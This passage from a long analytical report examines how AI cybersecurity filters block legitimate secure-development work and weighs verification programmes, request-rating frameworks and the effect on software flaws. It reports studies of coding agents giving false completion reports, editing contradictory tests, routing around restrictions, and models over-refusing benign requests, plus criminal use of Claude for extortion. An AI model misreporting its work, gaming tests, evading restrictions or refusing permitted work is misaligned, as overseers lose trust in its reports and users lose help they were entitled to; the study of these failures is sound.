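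The comparison is imperfect because a developer can ignore a false warning and carry on, whereas a block takes the help away. But it suggests a response missing from the list above. Developers who expect to be blocked may stop asking about security and keep using the assistant for everything else. The company would then record fewer blocks and could mistake the decline for an improvement in its filter.

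#### Legal restrictions on security research

Laws have discouraged security researchers before. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2001, Edward Felten's group at Princeton withdrew a conference paper on defeating digital music watermarks after receiving a letter saying they might be liable under the act. The group presented the work at another conference that August.

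In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. Two years later, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complexity of moving exploits across borders. The member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, after years of objections from researchers.

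These are individual cases, and survey evidence suggests that fear of the law changed behaviour less than the cases might imply. In a 2016 survey organised through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 per cent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw, but 92 per cent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure.

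A block should deter a developer much less than the threat of a lawsuit would, because the developer risks an account restriction at worst and can usually find another model the same day. But a developer with an optional hardening task often lacks the strong reasons that Felten and Hewlett-Packard's lawyers had to keep going or to seek an exemption.

### Agents working unattended

Developers increasingly leave AI agents to work alone, sometimes overnight. If a block interrupts one, nobody is there to decide what to do next, and the developer may learn what happened only from the agent's report.

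The blocked model usually can't write that report because the classifier has cut it off. A fallback model may finish the job. In a team of agents, the coordinating agent has to interpret whatever the blocked one left behind. A false report can therefore come from a model that was never blocked.

Sometimes the failure is easy to see because there is no new code to mistake for a finished repair. Pico (2026), a blogger, describes a Claude Code issue in which Opus 4.7 divided changes to an open-source project among five subagents, which are helpers that each take part of a job. Three refused to write any code, though one of them returned a detailed plan for the changes. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, found that when Opus 4.7 refused, it typically left the training script unedited and the output folder empty. In both cases the main model itself refused, apparently because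 it had misread a warning about malware, so a block by a separate classifier might look different.

Other agents keep working after a block. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve coding agents under restrictions that companies commonly impose, such as read-only files, limited network access and no administrator rights. The agents learned of each restriction only when an action failed. Some retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. Under the strictest rules, their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and relatively few runs stopped early.

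If agents treat a cybersecurity block in the same way, they will likely produce a plausible patch that nobody has tested against the original bug. Suppose an agent rewrites the length check in an image parser, but the filter stops it from reproducing the original crash. The agent can still hand over a patch that passes the ordinary tests.

More capable models may not be better at stopping. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents couldn't answer, with a search tool that refused to return irrelevant passages. For three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4 to 83.7 per cent. For the stronger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. Answering questions from documents is very different from fixing a parser, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer agent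 will stop when a tool refuses its request.

#### Whether agents report the failure

*Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't*, a blog post by Claude Fast, describes four agents that were denied permissions, did none of their work, and reported it complete. One claimed to have loaded data into a database it hadn't touched. The denials had nothing to do with cybersecurity filters, and Claude Fast sells a toolkit for managing agents, so it benefits if readers distrust theirs.

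Research on agents' reports in general provides better evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged, 69 per cent overstated the task's success.

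In one example, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine threw away every command it was supposed to run. A developer should fear a similar failure after a block. A security flaw may cause no error when the server restarts, so the first person to notice it could be an attacker.

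Reports can also mislead by omission. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested how much about the state of 37 tasks could be worked out from agents' reports, compared with the full record of their actions. The reports scored 52 per cent and the full record 93 per cent. A developer who reads only the report could easily miss that the agent skipped a step.

*Truthgate* (2026) found more honest behaviour. It tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on repair tasks with contradictory tests that no honest solution could all pass. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs. In one version of the experiment, it edited the contradictory test in nine of twelve runs and said the job was done, but it mentioned the edit each time. With so few runs, the true rate of concealment could be as high as about 8 per cent. The tasks were also much simpler than overnight work on a large codebase.

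None of these studies blocked an agent with a cybersecurity restriction and then compared the agent's report with the code. Researchers could adapt the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues to do this by adding repair tasks, a hidden test for each flaw, and human review of the final reports.

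## Judging requests by technical content and verifying users

AI companies could spare developers most of these workarounds by blocking fewer legitimate requests. To do so without helping attackers, they can judge each request by what the answer would enable, or they can check who is asking.

### Five dimensions of a request

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a way to judge requests by their technical content. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. They advise companies to weigh how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help defenders, using five dimensions:

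| Dimension | What experts rate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is hostile | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains | Non-expert to expert with ten or more years' experience |
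| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

A request's offensive action contribution depends on how much work an attacker would have left. Scanning private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, because the attacker would still have to exploit them. If the user also wants an exploit for each flaw, the contribution is meaningful. If the assistant must then find vulnerable targets online and attack them, it does nearly all of the attacker's work.

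Technical complexity increases both the risk and the benefit of answering a request, because a difficult answer adds more to what unskilled attackers and inexperienced defenders can do.

To develop the dimensions, security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment. Each pair suggested that a dimension was missing or badly defined, and the experts kept revising until they could find no obvious counterexamples. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the work, describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement.

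One request shows why the experts ignored stated purpose. The user supplies credentials for a company's cloud storage and asks the assistant to find files whose names suggest passwords or keys, download them, and delete the past day's audit logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the actions were identical. The experts thought the request contributed meaningfully to an attack, offered little defensive benefit, and would rarely come from an honest user. By those ratings, the models should have refused both versions.

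Linder and colleagues conclude that stated purpose is an unreliable basis for a decision. That is clearly true of innocent explanations, because an attacker can easily invent one. An admission of malice is more informative, because an honest user has no reason to make one. Anthropic sensibly prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from users it has verified.

The dimensions also distinguish between requests on the same topic. Suppose two users ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, lists both under the same heading, since intruders use automatic start-up to stay in a system. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

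### Scoring three tasks

The scores below apply Linder and colleagues' category definitions to three tasks that a developer with a faulty image parser would bring to an assistant. Linder and colleagues did not rate these tasks. The scores are the writer's own and assume that the parser belongs to a modestly popular program.

| | Fix a known overflow | Write a fuzz harness | Write a working exploit to prove the fix |
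|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Negligible | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Occasional | Quite uncommon |
| Decision under the strictest example rule | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The strictest of the three example rules allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

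The fix carries out no part of an attack. An attacker could compare the old and new code to find the flaw, but that is little use against software whose users have already received the fix. The rule allows the fix, although its defensive benefit counts as only moderate because it repairs a single narrow vulnerability.

The harness resembles the scan for common vulnerabilities, so its contribution is minimal. Its benefit is significant because fuzzing can reveal many different memory errors. The risk is harder to score. Most crashes only stop the program, which suggests a low score, but the definition also covers extreme cases. If the parser ran on hundreds of millions of phones, an expert could reasonably raise the risk from low to medium, and that change alone would require refusing the harness under the rule.

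The exploit does the main technical work of an attack and confirms only one repair. The strictest rule refuses it. Linder and colleagues also list decisions for two rules that use all five dimensions, and one combination of scores in their list matches the scores given to the exploit here. The more permissive of these two rules allows that combination, and the other refuses it.

A file that crashes only the old version is usually enough to check a repair, and would score close to the harness. Judging by content would therefore separate two requests that the leading models in CyberDualEval treated alike by refusing every proof of concept. The assistant could also offer part of what the user asked for. In a sample refusal from OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for companies seeking verified access, the assistant declines to build an exploit but offers a program that checks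 for the flaw.

#### Problems with the example rules

Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three rules, and they expect the strictest to block many useful requests. A more basic problem is that the strictest rule would block almost all ordinary programming if a company applied it to every request. It would even block converting pictures from JPG to PNG, which they give as an example of negligible defensive benefit. A company would first have to pick out the requests that concern security, as OpenAI's fast classifier does for GPT-6 Astra, and apply the rule only to those.

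The rule's exact threshold is also unclear. Linder and colleagues' wording requires only moderate benefit, but their table of decisions lists a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused. If the table is right, a model following the rule would refuse to fix a single overflow, because the repair is too narrow to count as a significant benefit.

Rarity can also decide the outcome. Two combinations in the same table differ only in how often legitimate users make the request, and the middle rule allows the common one but refuses the rare one. The experts reasonably treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, but this counts against specialists. Few developers ever burn secure-boot keys into eFuses, and an assistant should not refuse to help those who do because the task is rare.

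### Limits of rating requests

People assigned all the ratings, so a company that wanted an automatic filter would have to train a classifier on requests labelled by experts. That classifier would make its own mistakes and could learn to associate certain words with high risk, which is the problem the framework is meant to solve.

Experts don't always agree on the labels either. Some of those who worked on the framework thought that extracting data from NTDS.dit, the file where Windows servers keep password data, took the skill of an apprentice, and others thought it took a practitioner. They disagreed only slightly about offensive action contribution. Their ratings of expected frequency were highly subjective because they relied on experience from their own careers, and Linder and colleagues suggest using data from real traffic instead. Saebo's experts often disagreed too, so a company would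 need several people to rate each example.

The hardest problem is that an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, as the espionage group did in 2025. Linder and colleagues therefore consider their method necessary but insufficient, and want companies to look for patterns across requests. That would catch more attackers but also cause new mistaken blocks, because a repair and an attack can begin with the same series of requests.

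### Checking the target

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that an AI agent should, when it can, inspect the system it has been asked to test before deciding whether to help. In their work on website attacks, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they found that models often judge a target by its address alone. A model may refuse to help a developer who sets up a test site on their own machine under a real website's name, even though no outside system is involved.

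They sort targets into three groups. Agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always help with obvious practice targets. For any other target, the decision depends on context.

The eight models tested fell far short of this standard. In the easiest test, simple practice servers appeared under the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, though no real system was at risk. In a harder test, the researchers showed the agents genuine websites from the four forbidden sectors with vulnerable pages added, and Sonnet never refused. Agents inspected the site, recognised it as a real system and refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

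Different instructions in the two tests may explain part of this reversal, and the Claude and GPT models predate the stricter filters of 2026. But failure to recognise the target explains little of it. In a follow-up check, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the real sites 85 per cent of the time, yet it had not refused once in the test. Companies would have to train agents both to investigate the target and to act on what they find.

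Checking the target would help a web developer who tests a login form on a local copy of a site. It would help the maintainer of an image parser much less, because a library has no single target. A file that exploits the parser on the maintainer's laptop may work on every other computer running the same version. The maintainer's software isn't a practice target either, so the request falls into the large middle group, for which Jones and colleagues have not yet worked out rules.

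Their strictest category would also block some defenders. A hospital's own engineers, for example, could not get help testing its systems, even if they proved they were authorised to do so. Anthropic, by contrast, offers a small number of approved organisations access for authorised testing of critical systems.

### Narrowing the classifiers

A company can also keep its existing approach and define the forbidden area more carefully. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026. When it released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It produced new training data from those rules and retrained the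 classifier. In testing, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model.

The 85 per cent drop includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many harmful requests each version missed. Even so, the drop took only weeks, and one that large would be hard to achieve without removing a great many mistaken blocks.

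Biology was probably an easier case than cybersecurity. The users who gained most were asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, which are far from developing a weapon. Professional biologists gained much less because Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design after the change, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Developers doing secure coding work are more like professional biologists than people asking about symptoms, because tasks such as reproducing a crash use the same techniques as an attack.

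An invented example shows what this means for developers. Suppose a cybersecurity classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, of which 700 merely share vocabulary with attacks and 300 share techniques. A better classifier removes 90 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second:

```
blocks removed   = 630 + 60 = 690 (69%)
blocks remaining =  70 + 240 = 310
```

The company can truthfully announce that it has cut blocks by more than two-thirds, but a developer who mostly fuzzes parsers and reproduces crashes will still run into four-fifths as many as before.

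The evidence on current models fits this pattern reasonably well. Anthropic has cut cybersecurity blocks sharply since June, so cyber classifiers can be narrowed. Yet in November, Opus 5.5 still failed about half of CyberDualEval's requests to find a flaw in source code. More detailed rules may not help much with these requests, because Anthropic's rules already allow them and the company needs a classifier that follows those rules.

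#### Limiting what users receive

Another option is to give users a model's findings without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. The company's Claude Security product uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but the user can't ask it for an exploit.

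This suits secure development well because the developer gets the strongest model's help with finding flaws. A flaw that Claude Security has found is also "already identified", so fixing it should count as benign. But the product launched only for Enterprise customers, who make the repair in Claude Code with whatever model they normally use, so the ordinary filters could still interrupt the fix. Somebody who scans software that other people run could also use the list of flaws to attack it.

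### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Demand for verified access grew as the filters became stricter. By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access and divided it into three tiers in October:

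| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
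| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days. It has since shortened that target for Defense Access and lengthened it to two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand has made reviews take even longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Individuals need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic may also ask them for a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. The requirements become stricter on 15 December, when Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

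In return, Anthropic gives users in every tier access to Mythos 5.2 as well as Opus and Sonnet models, and adjusts the safeguards for each tier. In the spring, only selected organisations could use a Mythos model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now runs the programme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing, exploit development and similar work. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

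Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue users. Until then, a verified individual has to choose between a newer model with full restrictions and an older one with fewer. Anthropic's lowest tier is better because it includes the company's strongest model.

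The difference between Blue and Red can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue removes the separate filters around Sol, but Sol itself had been trained to refuse these requests.

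OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to cover, so those figures don't show that Blue is useless for secure development. Comparable figures for tasks such as checking a patch or finding a flaw in one's own code would be much more useful to a developer deciding whether to apply, but OpenAI published none.

### Developers who don't apply

Both programmes are designed mainly for security professionals, and most people who do secure development work don't think of themselves that way. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need verification for everyday secure development, which is true when the classifiers work as intended. But if the classifiers wrongly block the developer with the image parser, that advice may keep the developer from applying to the programme that would reduce the blocks.

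Suppose that developer works alone and is blocked on a Tuesday afternoon, halfway through a fix. Under Anthropic's current target, an application sent that day should get an answer on Thursday. Some decisions come faster. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

OpenAI's process could easily take longer, because individuals need a physical security key and many developers don't own one. The developer would have to get the key, change how they sign in to their account, and then pass an identity check. Approval has no effect in Codex unless the user also switches on Daybreak before making a request.

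Few people would do all this to finish one repair. If applying takes an hour and each block wastes ten minutes, a developer recovers the time after six blocks, assuming that approval prevents all of them. That would take half a year for someone who is blocked once a month, but only a week or two for someone who is blocked every day.

Employers can make verification much more practical, because one Defense Access application covers a whole organisation. Anthropic suggests giving that access to developers who do security-related work as well as to the security team. On Team plans, approval applies automatically to every user. A company that applied before any of its developers were blocked could spare them the problem entirely, but small firms without a security team are the least likely to anticipate the need.

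### The case for verification

The companies mainly argue that they often can't tell a defender from an attacker by the text of a request. A claim of authorisation in the prompt doesn't solve this, and in the competition data, prompts with such claims were refused more often. An identity check is harder to fake and gives the company someone to hold responsible.

Verification also lowers the base rate of malicious requests. In the earlier example with 100 malicious requests in a million, the strict threshold missed one malicious request and blocked 9,999 legitimate ones. Suppose verification keeps out nine in ten attackers, so that a million requests from verified users include only 10 malicious ones. The loose threshold, which misses a tenth of malicious requests, would still miss only one, but it would block about 1,000 legitimate requests instead of 9,999.

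Attackers who get past user verification may be more dangerous than average, because they had the patience to pass the check or the skill to steal a verified account. That is a good reason for OpenAI to require hardware keys, which are much harder to steal remotely than passwords.

OpenAI also argues that defenders have limited time, because it expects attackers to use AI at far greater speed and scale. It wants trusted defenders to have the strongest tools first. One early report gives this some support. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6 Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his comment to promote the model, so it is better evidence of what the model can do than of what a typical customer will get.

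In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called the two tiers a good first step. He said Blue closed the gap that had kept Hugging Face's staff from using frontier models during the break-in at their company. But he also thought organisations should rely mainly on controls in their own systems, such as limits on what an agent can reach. Verifying the user doesn't stop an agent from going beyond its instructions.

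### Objections to verification

The most immediate drawback of verification is the loss of privacy. A developer has to hand over an identity document to get fewer mistaken blocks on ordinary work. Anthropic also requires data retention, with exceptions for some organisations, to look for misuse. Retention is reasonable for a tool with looser safeguards, but a contractor working on a client's unreleased product may have no right to agree to it.

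Access also depends on location and nationality. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. These criteria respond to real risks, but a careful developer can fail them because of a government's laws. The export controls of June 2026 also gave foreign companies reason to worry that the US government could take their access away.

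Verification also gives AI companies power over competition in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they gain this power by deciding which defenders get the best models. The paperwork favours established firms. A small testing company without recognised credentials can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

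The companies have tried to reduce the inequality with subsidies. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of Claude credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Both could do a lot of good, but a subsidy doesn't help a developer who can't pass the eligibility check.

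Finally, the checks themselves go wrong. In August 2026, several people wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that their approved access had vanished. The user who started the thread had held access for more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical fault and told the user to apply again, but the user was then found ineligible. OpenAI has since apologised and confirmed that it removed access from some Blue users because of its own error. But its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A developer can usually reword a blocked request, but has much less information to act on after an unexplained rejection.

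### Combining the two approaches

Linder and colleagues suggest setting a different policy for each level of verification. For the image parser, a company could let everyone fix the overflow, write the harness and reproduce the crash, but reserve the working exploit for verified users. Ordinary developers would then rarely need to prove who they are, and a classifier that wrongly scored a harness as medium-risk would do less harm to verified users.

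Both companies' current programmes reserve exploit development for approved organisations. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library alone may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, but can't get help writing one from either company by verifying as an individual.

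## Whether the restrictions leave software more vulnerable

AI cybersecurity restrictions may leave a flaw in software if they keep a maintainer from showing that it is serious, or if a developer gives up on a repair after being mistakenly blocked. They may also keep a criminal from exploiting the flaw. The restrictions could therefore leave more flaws in software and still reduce the harm from attacks.

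The restrictions probably increase the number of flaws in software or leave it about the same. Refusing to help an attacker doesn't repair the program being targeted, so the restrictions have almost no way to reduce flaws. They do occasionally prevent a bad patch, since an assistant can introduce a new flaw while fixing an old one. Their effect on harm is harder to predict. They could increase or reduce it, because harm also depends on how many attacks they prevent.

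### A simple estimate

Four numbers determine how many flaws the restrictions add:

```
added flaws = security tasks attempted with assistants
              x share wrongly blocked
              x share of blocked tasks then dropped
              x flaws each task would have prevented
```

Say the restrictions raise the number of flaws by a fraction v and cut exploitation of the average flaw by a fraction a. If harm is proportional both to the number of flaws and to how often attackers exploit each one, then:

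```
harm with restrictions = harm without them x (1 + v) x (1 - a)
harm falls when a > v / (1 + v)
```

For instance, if the restrictions doubled the number of flaws, they would have to cut the exploitation of each flaw by more than half to do any good. The two cases below use invented numbers and assume that software would contain 1,000,000 flaws without the restrictions.

| | Mild case | Severe case |
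|---|---|---|
| Security tasks attempted | 10 million | 10 million |
| Wrongly blocked | 5% | 40% |
| Dropped after a block | 20% | 50% |
| Flaws prevented per task | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Added flaws | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Increase in flaws (v) | 0.2% | 10% |
| Break-even cut in exploitation (a) | 0.2% | 9.1% |

The restrictions reduce harm if they prevent more than about one attack in 500 in the mild case, or more than one in eleven in the severe case.

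### Which inputs decide the result

The severe case adds fifty times as many flaws as the mild one because the share of tasks blocked is eight times as high and the other two inputs that differ are each 2.5 times as high. Researchers have measured some of these inputs much better than others.

The share of requests blocked is the best measured, but the results range from none of 200 Endor Labs repair tasks to about half of CyberDualEval's requests to find a flaw. Nobody has measured the share dropped.

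Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source software, provides some evidence on how many flaws a task prevents. In November 2024, Google reported that AI-written fuzz harnesses had found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The harnesses covered 272 projects, so they found about one vulnerability for every ten projects and fewer per harness. An estimate of 0.02 to 0.05 flaws prevented per task therefore looks reasonable, though OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these projects for years, and code that nobody has fuzzed would probably yield more.

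Repairs prevent far more flaws per task than searches do, because the flaw is already known to exist. But the original Fable 5 produced a working and secure fix in only 19 per cent of Endor Labs' tasks. Any flaws that the patches introduce also reduce the net number prevented. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites warnings from the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can create new risks.

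The number of tasks and the total stock of flaws are both unknown, but only their ratio matters. In the mild case, assistants with no restrictions would prevent 200,000 flaws, a fifth of the stock. In the severe case they would prevent 500,000, or half the stock, which is a very optimistic estimate of what assistants can do. If they would prevent only a tenth of the stock, blocking 40 per cent of tasks and losing half of those would raise the number of flaws by only 2 per cent. The severe case therefore depends on assistants being extremely useful for security and very badly filtered.

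The estimate also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although attackers ignore most of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. At that rate, attackers would exploit about nine of the 2,000 added flaws in the mild case and about 450 of the 100,000 in the severe one. The true numbers could be higher, because developers often fix a flaw before publishing it, but these flaws would remain unfixed.

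### What AI has found and fixed

The largest body of evidence on AI-assisted defence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software for flaws with a Mythos model. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

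By October, Anthropic had claimed at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. According to The Hacker News, the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That extrapolation is generous because the partners who found the most had the most reason to answer.

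Outsiders can see far less. VulnCheck traced 442 vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products, and these never appear in Anthropic's public ledger. The two counts are therefore compatible, but outsiders can't check most of the larger one.

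The severity ratings need more caution than the counts. By May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found a bigger gap among flaws for which the ledger gave ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way.

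The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and is built into a vast number of devices, received such a list on 5 November. It reported 45 vulnerabilities and came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

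Stenberg still thought the reports were high quality, because 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. But users had never run into most of these problems, and the team was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may have more serious undiscovered flaws.

### Finding and patching

Models have become so good at finding flaws that people struggle to review them all. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

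Patching is slow too. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic noted that most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on an overworked community. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The record had barely improved by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 7,349 findings in the public ledger were marked as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which is unfair to the maintainers because they had not been told about most of them. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws that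 Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

Even that figure is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched, while its ledger listed 202. On the dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a fix arrives any time after the report, and the ledger is updated only occasionally, in bulk. Many of the November reports were also quite new.

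Patching is much faster when the person who knows about a flaw also controls the code. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Curl's maintainers dealt with 30 of their 41 real problems within two weeks, though few of those were vulnerabilities. The proposed patches were occasionally almost right, but more often someone had to read through an overlong report and write the fix.

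How much harm a block does depends on which of these steps it interrupts. If a project already has hundreds of unread reports, blocking one more search does little harm, because nobody would have fixed any flaw it found for months. Blocking a repair does much more. A developer whose image parser has never been examined has no such backlog, so a blocked search could leave in place a flaw that they would have fixed the same afternoon.

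Current filters seem badly matched to this bottleneck. Validation is one of the steps where capacity is scarcest, and it is also where the filters are strictest. In CyberDualEval, the five leading models refused every request for a proof of concept. More searching won't help much if the people checking the results can't use the best tools.

### The cost of an older model

A fallback can leave flaws behind even when the developer finishes the task. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, while earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 in Firefox 148. If both searches had been equally thorough, the older model would have missed more than 90% of the flaws.

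Mozilla's results may not reflect a difference between the models, which examined different releases. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time or learnt from the first. When Anthropic compared models directly on known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 found about nine-tenths as many as Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true", but he gives no test results to support this.

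The uncertainty matters because many more developers probably accept a fallback than drop the task. In the mild case, filters wrongly block 500,000 tasks and developers drop 100,000 of them. If the other 400,000 all go to an older model that misses a tenth of the flaws, that adds 800 flaws to the 2,000 from dropped tasks. If the model misses nine-tenths, it adds 7,200, and the restrictions then have to cut exploitation by about 0.9 per cent to break even.

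The loss is probably closer to the low end for repairs. Endor called Fable 5's performance at fixing vulnerabilities middling, so developers may lose little when an older model writes the patch. A stronger model seems to make the most difference in finding the subtlest flaws.

### What attackers can do instead

Attackers have used restricted models in crimes besides the 2025 espionage campaign. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believed this seller couldn't have built working malware without AI.

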